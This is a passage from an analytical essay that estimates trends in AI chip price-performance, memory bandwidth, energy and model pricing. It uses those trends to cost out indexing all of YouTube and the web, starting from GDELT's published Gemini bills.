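The estimate covers 24 chips, including Nvidia's main data-centre chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and Huawei's Ascend line. For each chip, the researchers estimated the number sold in a quarter, the price and the speed. They measured speed as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so this measure puts chips that use different number formats on roughly the same scale.

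The average for a quarter is

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i s_i \times n_i}{\sum_i c_i \times n_i}$$

where s is a chip's speed, c its price in constant 2025 dollars and n the number sold. This is the same as weighting each chip's performance per dollar by the money spent on it. The last quarter of 2025 works out as follows, with performance per dollar expressed relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of 26,000 dollars.

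| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending (billion dollars) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.33, or about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92, or 5.6 × 10¹¹.

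Those two quarters alone imply growth of 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI fitted a trend line through all twelve quarters and got 49 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. The line is steeper because price-performance barely moved for the first year and a half and then rose sharply.

From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year. Most of the money went on the H100, whose price slipped from 30,000 dollars in 2023 to 28,000 in 2024. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 per cent a year later, and price-performance roughly doubled within a year. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose by only 2 or 3 per cent, since most buyers had switched. The next jump probably depends on Nvidia's Rubin chips, but Nvidia had recorded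 no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter, according to Epoch AI.

The series therefore contains one change of generation. The interval of 36 to 66 per cent reflects the scatter among the twelve quarters, but it doesn't account for the chance that Blackwell was an unusually good or poor generation.

The series also uses peak speeds and purchase prices. Each chip has one representative price, except the H100, which has one for each year, so later discounts on other chips don't appear. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI priced those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. That leaves out most of the profit margin an outside buyer would pay, which is partly why the TPU v6e appears to offer two and a half times the performance per dollar of a GB300.

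This choice affects the level of the series more than its growth. Counting only Nvidia's chips in the first and last quarters (the A100 and H100 at the start, the H100, GB200 and GB300 at the end) lowers the final value from 2.33 to 2.13 and raises growth between the two quarters from 40 to 46 per cent a year.

Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and chips are only part of the server cost. Unless buildings, cooling and networks improve as fast per dollar as chips, the cost of running a FLOP falls more slowly than the chip figures imply.

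### The earlier estimate of 37 per cent

Epoch AI earlier estimated that hardware performance per dollar improved by 37 per cent a year. That estimate used its dataset of machine-learning hardware, which lists each chip's release price. It counted every chip equally, regardless of how many were sold, and covered a longer period. Our World in Data, which republishes the data as 32-bit speeds, notes that AI training usually uses shorter number formats, which chips process faster. Chip designers have focused much of their effort on those formats, so a 32-bit series probably misses some of the gain.

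The longer period can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has about 200 times the performance in bit-operations, so a dollar buys about 36 times as much performance. That is also a growth rate of 49 per cent a year over nine years.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides a third estimate, based on Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years (62 per cent growth a year), while release prices doubled every 5.03 years (15 per cent a year). Price-performance therefore grew about 41 per cent a year (1.62 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.41). The researchers argue that some earlier studies understated progress by giving too much weight to chips hardly anyone used.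 Their figure for annual growth in 16-bit speed is 26 to 37 percentage points higher than those studies found.

The estimates of 37, 41 and 49 per cent differ less than they appear to, since even the lowest is within Epoch AI's new interval. For a long projection, 40 per cent seems a safer central figure than 49, because the 49 per cent estimate is based on three years that ended just after a big jump.

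### Memory bandwidth

A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can multiply anything by them. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, therefore limits some jobs more than arithmetic speed does.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains why faster arithmetic helps a model read more than it helps it write. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so each parameter it fetches is used in many calculations, and arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it can read. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time and needs its parameters again for each one, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. Operators can reduce the waiting by serving many requests together. An indexing job that reads an hour of video and writes a one-line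 label gets most of the benefit of faster arithmetic, but one that writes a full transcript gets less.

Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than computing speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that peak computation grew about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of a chip's memory both double every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which is growth of about 23 per cent a year. Chip prices have also risen, so a dollar buys only about 7 per cent more bandwidth each year.

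Suppose half the cost of a job depends on arithmetic, which gets 41 per cent cheaper to buy in this sense each year, and half on bandwidth, which improves by 7 per cent. After a year the job costs

$$\frac{0.5}{1.41} + \frac{0.5}{1.07} \approx 0.82$$

of what it did before. The saving is 18 per cent, against 29 per cent for a job that depends on arithmetic alone. The longer this goes on, the more of the bill is for memory.

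AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips on top of each other next to the processor. Taller stacks are harder to make, and Ma and Patterson report that the price of high-bandwidth memory rose by a factor of 1.35 between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. From 2022 to 2025, the price of ordinary computer memory fell to 0.54 of its starting level per gigabyte and 0.45 per unit of bandwidth, so a dollar bought about 23 per cent more capacity and 30 per cent more bandwidth each year. But fitting more ordinary memory onto each chip is getting harder. Capacity per chip used to quadruple every three to six years, and the latest quadrupling, from a chip released in 2014, will take more than ten.

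New systems can still improve faster than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computation had grown 2.6-fold. The calculation, described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, models agents that each have 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and send about 1,000 new tokens per request. The result depends on memory size, bandwidth and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By this measure, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s.

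When Epoch AI tested the model on real hardware, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted speed. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain from the next generation, about 2.2-fold per chip. Indexing reads each document once, which is a very different workload from agents reusing a long context, so the 2.6-fold growth in peak computation is probably the better guide for indexing. Both figures cover all the chips in use, regardless of price.

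### Energy and storage

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power consumption of Nvidia's chips doubled only every 15 years. Given their figure for speed, 16-bit computation per watt rose by about 55 per cent a year, so the energy for one operation fell by about a third each year.

Whole systems have improved less than chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, their power needs 2.0-fold and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew about 32 per cent a year. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, quotes the study's figure for energy efficiency as 1.34-fold a year. The study came out in April 2025 and covers little of the Blackwell period, which may explain part of the gap with the chip figures. Networks and cooling, which add to cost and power use without doing any arithmetic, may explain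 some of the rest.

Energy is a small part of the cost of computing. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs 38 billion dollars to build and equip and 0.9 billion a year to run, so five years of operation add only 12 per cent to the initial cost. Efficient chips matter more because power is limited than because they save money. An owner who can draw only one gigawatt from the grid can do 55 per cent more computation with chips that are 55 per cent more efficient.

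Ma and Patterson say the capacity of a flash chip still doubles every three years, or grows 26 per cent a year. Capacity per dollar can grow more slowly. Storage is a minor cost for text and a larger one for video. At 7,000 bytes a page, the text of 250 billion web pages fits in 1,750 terabytes. YouTube's 280,000 years of footage would take about 1.1 million terabytes at one megabit per second, even with only one copy of each video.

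### The shortage of 2026

Ma and Patterson report that unexpected demand made the price of all kinds of memory and storage surge in 2026, though they don't say by how much. They expect the long-run pattern to return, in which ordinary memory gets cheaper and high-bandwidth memory gets more expensive.

Chip rental prices also rose. Joan Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserved H100s by 15 per cent between August and October, from 5.19 to 5.97 dollars an hour. The smaller cloud companies Lambda, Runpod and Nebius raised their list prices too. The H100 shipped in 2022, and chips of that age normally get cheaper to rent every quarter.

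Westenberg attributes the rise to demand for AI computation, especially from agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Scarce memory may have contributed by making new servers more expensive, but there is little evidence of how much.

At 5.97 dollars an hour, renting the chip continuously for six months costs about 26,000 dollars, the price of buying it. The rent also covers the server, electricity, building and the cloud company's profit. A developer's rent can therefore rise while new chips are offering more performance per dollar, as it did that autumn.

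### The price of a given result

People who want to transcribe a recording care what an acceptable transcript costs, not how many FLOP it takes. The price of a fixed level of capability, using benchmark scores as a proxy for quality, comes closer to that cost. Two studies have measured how fast this price falls.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived price lists for AI models from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. This matters because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use. The researchers then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

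$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\left(\frac{Y}{1-Y}\right) + \beta_2 t$$

where Y is the score as a fraction and t is time. The coefficient β₂ is the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. It implied that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science and mathematics. On a test of software engineering the estimate was similar, but with only 21 data points it was also compatible with no fall at all. When the researchers kept the poor-value models in the data, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

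*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a later Epoch AI study, which found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold per year. The study tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score over time on five benchmarks. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the study, lists them as two mathematics tests, the science test GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and a set of mystery games. Prices fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. They fell faster on the mathematics tests, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and more slowly on the games, by a factor of 7 to 10.

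In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered GPQA Diamond questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for 0.04 cents per question. The score was 81.25 per cent of answers right on a test with four choices per question, or 75 per cent after correcting for guessing.

The two studies cover different periods and tests, which could explain the gap between their estimates of 5- to 10-fold and 13-fold. Both found that prices fall fastest for the best performance. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual fall for the highest band of science scores and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. Epoch AI found that the price of a given score drops by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. One explanation, which Epoch AI didn't test, is that the first company to reach a level can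 charge a premium until competitors catch up. For tasks that an old, cheap model can already do, prices will probably fall much less than 13-fold next year.

Hardware can explain only a small part of these declines. If chips delivered 1.49 times the performance per dollar and the total fall was 13-fold, other causes must account for the remaining factor of 8.7. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for about 16 per cent of the fall. The other causes include smaller models that match older, larger ones, better software for running them, and companies accepting lower margins.

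Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep the price of using them close to the cost of the chips. After dividing out the improvement in hardware, they were left with a price fall of about threefold a year, which they credit to better algorithms. That estimate depends on competition having already eliminated profit margins. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, raised the opposite problem, that investors have been covering AI companies' losses and so part of the price cut is a subsidy. If so, some of the fall could reverse.

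Benchmarks also overstate the trend because developers can train models specifically to do well on them, and real customers don't move to the cheapest suitable model every week. People also keep choosing better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period, because the newest models were larger and wrote more before answering.

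The token prices that businesses paid in 2026 combine all these effects. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Its American customers paid an average of 1.15 dollars per million tokens in March and 68 cents by early September, a fall of 41 per cent. March was a peak, which makes the fall look larger. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, and many customers had moved to cheaper models. The share of use going to the most advanced models fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September. Such a shift can lower the average even if no model gets cheaper. Amazon raised its H100 rents at about the same time, which also suggests that token prices don't closely follow the cost of chips.

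### Cheaper computation and more of it

The AI industry's purchases of computing power are growing much faster than computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

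If performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year for total performance to grow 2.5-fold. The quarterly data behind the 49 per cent figure show that the balance between hardware improvement and spending can shift considerably from one year to the next.

| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
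| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

In 2024, most of the growth in computing power bought came from higher spending. In 2025, better chips contributed slightly more than higher spending because Blackwell arrived that year. Over the full three years, spending accounted for most of the growth, rising about 16-fold between the first and last quarters while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold.

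According to Westenberg, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend more than 700 billion dollars on data centres and equipment in 2026, up from about 410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter, double the second-quarter figure. It shipped about 65 per cent more chips, and the average chip was more powerful.

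This spending does not make a particular job cheaper. A company with 2.5 times as many H100-equivalents can process 2.5 times as much video, but most of the extra capacity comes from spending more money.

### Choosing a rate

The right rate depends on what stays the same from one year to the next.

| What stays the same | Rate to use | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which mostly reads, on purchased chips | Chip price-performance | 37 to 49 per cent more per dollar each year |
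| The model, which mostly writes, on purchased chips | Memory bandwidth per dollar, as a lower limit | About 7 per cent more per dollar each year |
| The model and the type of chip, rented by the hour | The rental price of that chip | Up 15 per cent from August to October 2026 for Amazon's H100s |
| The quality of the result, with any model | Price at fixed capability | 1.7-fold to 13-fold cheaper each year, and least for easy tasks |
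| Nothing, because the question is how much computation the industry can do | Computing power sold | 2.5-fold more each year |

Rates from different rows shouldn't be multiplied. The 13-fold fall in price at fixed capability already includes the gain from better chips, so adding the 49 per cent on top would count that gain twice.

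## The cost of reading and indexing everything once

The easiest way to estimate the cost of a very large indexing job is to start from a smaller one whose cost was published. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, wanted to let journalists search television by story instead of by keyword. It ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash over the Internet Archive's television news collection, about 1.4 million hours from the past quarter-century. The model processed only the closed captions, which contain about 10 billion words.

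The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At Cataloging 12M Stories Across 1.4M Hours* describes a catalogue of 12.7 million stories with pointers to the 50.7 million clips in which they appear. Each entry also lists topics, places, emotions, and people or organisations. The cataloguing cost about 42,900 dollars, or 3.1 cents per hour of television.

### The bill

The GDELT Project's *Behind The Scenes* breaks the cost into three items. The table sets them beside the cost implied by the token counts.

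| Item | Billion tokens | Price per million tokens (dollars) | Published cost (dollars) | Tokens × price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the captions | 38.0 | 0.15 | 5,693 | 5,700 |
| Writing the catalogue entries | 13.8 | 1.25 | 17,322 | 17,250 |
| Reasoning | 15.9 | 1.25 | 15,861 | 19,875 |
| Total | 67.7 | | 42,900 | 42,825 |

The published items add up to 38,876 dollars, about 4,000 less than the published total. The mistake is almost certainly in the reasoning line, where 15,861 looks like the number of tokens in millions, printed as dollars. The model wrote 15.9 billion reasoning tokens, which Google charges for at the same rate as the answer, 1.25 dollars per million. Those tokens cost about 19,800 dollars, which brings the three items to about 42,800.

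Reading accounted for 56 per cent of the tokens but 13 per cent of the cost, because each token the model writes costs more than eight times as much as one it reads. The price gap is partly due to hardware, since slow memory slows writing more than reading.

GDELT also paid to read about three times as many tokens as the captions alone would normally require, since ten billion English words usually make about 12.5 billion tokens. The files averaged 10.4 characters per word, against 6.5 in a later GDELT job, so they probably included time codes and formatting. Removing these would have cut the total bill by at most 9 per cent, and the catalogue needs the time codes to point to clips.

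GDELT could have saved much more by turning reasoning off, but its tests without reasoning produced many hallucinations, meaning entries with no basis in the broadcast. With reasoning on, GDELT found no measurable hallucinations. The post gives no sample size or error rates, so the result is better evidence about this task than about indexing in general.

GDELT translated the archive into English without using reasoning. The GDELT Project's *Reaching Nearly 3M Global TV News Broadcasts Totaling 6B Seconds* reports that the job used 109 billion tokens and cost 74,634 dollars for 1.7 million hours, or about 4.4 cents an hour. At the same batch prices, that bill implies that nearly half the tokens were output, as expected for a translation. A job with no reasoning can therefore cost more per hour than the catalogue did if the model has to write out everything it reads.

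The cost of writing is also hard to predict. GDELT found that the size of a broadcast's captions had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of tokens the model wrote for catalogue entries and 0.57 with the number it wrote for reasoning. Caption length therefore explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the first and 32 per cent in the second. The model could write at most 65,000 tokens per broadcast, so the writing for 1.37 million broadcasts could have cost at most about 111,000 dollars. It actually cost a third of that. GDELT recommends running a random sample first.

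### From television to YouTube

Omdia estimates that YouTube holds 280,000 years of footage, or about 2.45 billion hours. At 3.1 cents an hour, cataloguing all of it would cost about $76 million. A year of uploads at 500 hours a minute is 263 million hours, which would add about $8 million. Google could easily afford either amount.

The calculation assumes that every video already has captions, as American news broadcasts usually do. For channels without them, transcription is an extra cost, which published indexing bills may leave out. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini To Catalog A Year Of Ukraine TV News Coverage* (2025) describes cataloguing 46,200 hours from eight channels in Belarus, Iran, Russia and Ukraine for 1,190 dollars, after Chirp, Google's speech recognition system, had transcribed the broadcasts. The catalogue used 935 million input tokens, 349 million output tokens and 492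 million reasoning tokens, which cost 1,191 dollars at the same prices, so the reported bill cannot include transcription.

Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, its price list as of late 2026, gives an effective price of 0.51 cents a minute for its dedicated transcription model. That is about 31 cents an hour, ten times what GDELT paid per hour for the catalogue. At this price, transcribing those 46,200 hours would cost about 14,000 dollars, and transcribing all of YouTube would cost 750 million. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper general model, could transcribe an hour of speech for about 3 cents at Google's batch prices, which are discounted by about half for customers who can wait for the results. It may make more mistakes, especially with noisy recordings or less common languages, so a team should compare the two models on a sample before choosing.

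Speech is also denser in news than in much of what people upload to YouTube. GDELT's captions average 120 words a minute, while a video of someone playing a game or the piano may have hardly any speech. That would make an hour of YouTube cheaper to index than an hour of television.

YouTube's shorter videos could instead raise the cost. They average five minutes, while a GDELT broadcast lasted an hour on average. Most broadcasts used at least 1,500 reasoning tokens, however simple they were. If each of YouTube's 29 billion videos also used 1,500, reasoning would cost 54 million dollars instead of the 35 million implied by scaling up by the hour. The increase could be smaller, because a 30-second clip should need less reasoning than a news programme and a team could put dozens of clips into one request. But a budget based only on hours would miss the cost of reasoning about each video.

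The final assumption is that YouTube needs a catalogue as detailed as GDELT's, which lists about nine stories per broadcast and every mention of each. Giving each video a single 50-token label, written without reasoning, would cost about 12 million dollars in total, with 10 million for reading the captions and 2 million for writing the labels. That index would help people find videos, but not particular moments within them.

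### Watching the pictures

A model has to process a video's frames to index what captions leave out, such as a silent demonstration, a chart or the text on a shop sign. At Gemini's default of about 100 tokens per second for pictures and sound, an hour of video is 360,000 tokens, about 13 times as many as GDELT's captions. That rate relies on the low-resolution setting of 66 tokens per frame. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to perform competitively at 66 tokens instead of 258, according to a passage from the company that Willison quotes. The model also processes the audio, so this method needs no separate transcription.

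The table gives the cost of both methods for all of YouTube at Google's batch prices. It assumes that every model would generate as many tokens per hour as GDELT's did, 21,400 including reasoning.

| Model | Price per million tokens, reading / writing (dollars) | From captions (million dollars) | From pictures and sound (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.05 / 0.20 | 14 | 55 |
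| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 / 1.25 | 76 | 198 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 2027 | 0.75 / 3.75 | 247 | 860 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.00 / 10.00 | 660 | 2,300 |

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has the same batch prices as the model GDELT used, processing the video would cost 2.6 times as much as processing captions. Input would make up about two thirds of the cost, compared with 13 per cent for GDELT's job, so frame rate and resolution would affect the cost more than the length of the catalogue entries. Using high resolution throughout would triple the input and raise the total from 198 to about 460 million dollars.

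The choice of model matters even more. Working from captions costs 47 times as much with the most expensive model in the table as with the cheapest. If hardware performance per dollar improves by 40 per cent a year, it would take more than eleven years to cut a bill by that much. GDELT reported results only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show whether the cheapest model could write a reliable catalogue.

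Prices within a product line can also rise. Google is selling Gemini 3.8 Flash at an introductory half price until 31 December 2026. Its batch price will then be 75 cents per million input tokens, five times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model is presumably better, but a team that budgets for "the Flash model" without checking the version could get its costs wrong by a factor of five.

Some models are poorly suited to indexing large video collections. Gemini Omni Flash, Google's model for generating and editing video, uses up to 5,792 tokens per second of input video. At the standard price of $1.50 per million tokens, processing all of YouTube with it could cost $77 billion.

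The average price businesses pay is rarely as low as the lowest list price. GDELT's 42,900 dollars works out to 63 cents per million tokens, reading and writing combined, even though most of its tokens cost only 15 cents per million. Roytburg reports that American companies were paying a similar average of 68 cents in September 2026, with OpenAI's customers averaging 48 cents and Anthropic's 90 cents.

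### Indexing the web

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web has about 510 trillion tokens of text. Reading it at 15 cents per million tokens would cost about 77 million dollars, with a range of 20 million to 315 million across their 95 per cent interval. Removing near-duplicates first might halve the cost.

Estimates often leave out the cost of what the model writes. Writing a 100-token description for each of 250 billion pages would take 25 trillion output tokens, which would add $31 million at $1.25 per million tokens. An average page has about 2,000 tokens, and if the model wrote as much per token read as it did in GDELT's job, including the reasoning, the output would cost about $500 million, more than six times the cost of reading.

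Embedding is much cheaper because the model writes no text and Google charges nothing for output. Google Cloud offers the open model multilingual-e5-small at 0.75 cents per million tokens in batch mode. Embedding the whole indexed web with it would cost about 4 million dollars. A search engine could then match questions to passages by meaning, but it would have no descriptions or story lists to show.

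Embedding video directly is expensive at Google's list prices. The cheapest option, which produces up to four embeddings per minute, costs 0.05 cents per second of footage, or 4.4 billion dollars for 8.8 trillion seconds. That is over 20 times the cost of having Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite process all the footage and write the catalogue. Embedding the catalogue's text would add only a few million dollars.

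### Checking the web estimate against chip prices

List prices include profit margins and sometimes subsidies, so it is worth estimating the same job from the hardware up. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a stand-in, suppose the model has 41 billion active parameters, like the open model Inkling. Reading a token then takes 8.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and reading the indexed web takes

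$$510 \times 10^{12} \times 8.2 \times 10^{10} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At a quarter of that speed it does 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the job needs about 46 million chip-hours, or 5,300 H100s running for a year. At Amazon's October price of $5.97 per chip-hour, the rent is about $280 million, nearly four times the $77 million from Google's price list.

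Buying the chips gives a lower figure. If an H100 costs 26,000 dollars and lasts a little over three years, the job uses up about 44 million dollars' worth of chips, not counting servers, electricity and buildings. The list price falls between the two figures.

Several things could explain why Google can charge less than the rental estimate suggests. It runs its models on its own chips, which offer more performance per dollar than an H100. The rental price dates from a shortage and includes Amazon's profit. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also be smaller than 41 billion active parameters, and 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the speed. Any one of these would close a good part of the gap, so the check supports an estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for reading the web but does little to narrow that range.

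### Downloading, decoding and storing

The price of a model's tokens doesn't include the work of getting the content to the model. That work is trivial for captions. An hour of GDELT's captions takes up about 75 kilobytes, so captions for all of YouTube would fill about 180 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection could transfer in about four hours. An hour of low-quality video, at one megabit per second, takes up 450 megabytes, 6,000 times as much. Transferring all of YouTube's video at that quality over the same connection would take 2.8 years.

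The next job is decoding. Video files save space by storing a complete picture only every few seconds and recording the changes in between. To extract a particular frame, a computer usually has to start at the last complete picture and work forward, even if the model will look at only one frame per second. AI chips have special circuits for decoding. If one chip could decode 150 high-definition videos at once at normal speed, decoding YouTube would take 16 million chip-hours, or nearly 100 million dollars at Amazon's H100 price. A team could greatly reduce that cost by taking only the complete pictures, at the risk of missing something between them, or by working from low-resolution copies.

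Nvidia built a pipeline of this kind to prepare training data for Cosmos, its family of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. It decodes the footage, cuts it into clips at each shot change, discards poor clips, and uses a model to caption the rest. Nvidia's engineers started with about 20 million hours of video and extracted about 100 million clips of between 2 and 60 seconds, so they kept at most about 8 per cent of the footage. An indexing team would run most of the same steps but would have less reason to discard footage.

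When Nvidia launched Cosmos in January 2025, it said its pipeline could process 20 million hours of video in 14 days on its Blackwell chips, compared with more than three years on ordinary processors. At that speed, about 1.4 million hours a day, processing YouTube's existing footage would take 4.7 years. New uploads, at 720,000 hours a day, would use half the system's capacity. The speed depends on the number of chips, so a company could finish sooner by using more.

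Storing the footage can cost more than indexing it. One copy of YouTube at one megabit per second is about 1.1 million terabytes. At 20 dollars per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies charge for data that customers use often, storing it would cost 22 million dollars a month. In about nine months, that would exceed the 198 million dollars it would cost to have Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite watch everything. At five megabits per second, closer to high definition, storage would cost five times as much. Deleting each file after processing it and keeping only the index would avoid this cost, but every new pass would then need a new download. Archival storage is far cheaper, though reading the data back takes longer and usually costs extra.

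The index itself is small. GDELT's catalogue scaled up to YouTube would be about 24 trillion tokens, or around 100 terabytes of text.

An embedding index for the web is bigger. Suppose a team splits 510 trillion tokens into 500-token passages and stores the 384 four-byte numbers that multilingual-e5-small produces for each passage. The trillion or so embeddings would take up about 1,600 terabytes, nearly as much as the text. To answer searches quickly, the operator has to keep many of these numbers in memory or on flash drives. Memory and flash cost much more per terabyte than disks, and both surged in price in 2026. Storing one byte per number instead of four cuts the space by three quarters but loses a little accuracy.

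### What Google processes already

YouTube already does a good part of this work on new uploads. It has to decode each video to convert it into several sizes and formats. It also generates captions automatically for many languages, and its Content ID system compares uploads with recordings that copyright owners have registered. In May 2026 Google began testing Ask YouTube, a feature that answers a question by finding videos and jumping to the relevant part, as Pichai (2026) explained in *I/O 2026*. Google was due to release it across the United States that summer. Pointing to a moment in a video requires some record of what happens at each point, but Pichai did not say how many videos the feature covers or whether Google prepares that record in advance.

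One pass over YouTube is small compared with Google's total AI workload. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that its products and services were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year before and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The table shows how long each job would take at that rate.

| Job | Trillion tokens, read and written | Days of Google's May 2026 workload |
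|---|---|---|
| Catalogue YouTube from captions | 119 | 1.2 |
| Read the indexed web, with no output | 510 | 5 |
| Catalogue YouTube from pictures and sound | 935 | 9 |

The workload has kept growing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its model services for developers were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40 per cent from three months earlier and more than four times the level of a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, not counting Google's own products. If people upload 500 hours of video a minute, processing all of it at the default setting would take 180 million tokens a minute, about 0.6 per cent of that traffic.

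Token counts are an imperfect measure of computation. Software agents often send the same long history to a model again and again, and Google charges a tenth or less of its usual input rate for tokens it has saved from an earlier request. Google's monthly total probably includes many of these repeated tokens, while an indexing job reads almost everything for the first time. Indexing may therefore take more computation per token than Google's average traffic. Even if it took several times more, one pass over YouTube's footage would use only weeks of Google's capacity.

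### Indexing again

An estimate of the cost of reading everything "once" is usually too low, because people think of new questions and better models come out. GDELT has already gone back to its television archive several times. After the catalogue and the translation, it had Gemini sort 1.94 million hours of broadcasts into categories. The GDELT Project reports that reading the 50.1 billion input tokens cost $7,500. Gemini had to read the transcripts again because the earlier passes had not recorded the information needed for the new task.

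Cataloguing YouTube from captions costs 76 million dollars at the start, and keeping up with new uploads costs about 8 million a year. If a team also recatalogues everything every two years with a better model at the same price, its average cost rises to about 46 million dollars a year. A budget for new uploads alone would leave out more than four fifths of that.

If a team keeps a video's captions, or a detailed written description of the pictures, the next model can read that text with a fraction of the compute needed to process the footage again, although it can't find anything the first model left out. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers, generally can't be compared across models, so a team that changes its embedding model has to embed every passage again before it can search the whole collection.

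### Who can do it

The YouTube estimates are mostly useful for judging what Google could do. Another company could afford 76 million dollars, or even 198 million, but YouTube restricts automated access, and paying an AI company to process the footage doesn't give the customer a right to collect it. Google would pay the cost of running its own chips instead of list prices, and it would avoid most transfer and storage costs because the files are already in its data centres.

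GDELT could index 1.4 million hours of television because the Internet Archive had spent years recording the broadcasts and saving their captions. Libraries, broadcasters and companies that own footage are in a similar position. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, cataloguing an archive of 100,000 hours would cost about 3,100 dollars from captions, or 8,100 dollars from the pictures and sound.

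## The cost of training on everything

Reading the indexed web once with a cheap model would cost tens of millions of dollars. Training on the same text costs far more, because a developer with that much data also wants a much larger model.

### Why doubling the data quadruples the computation

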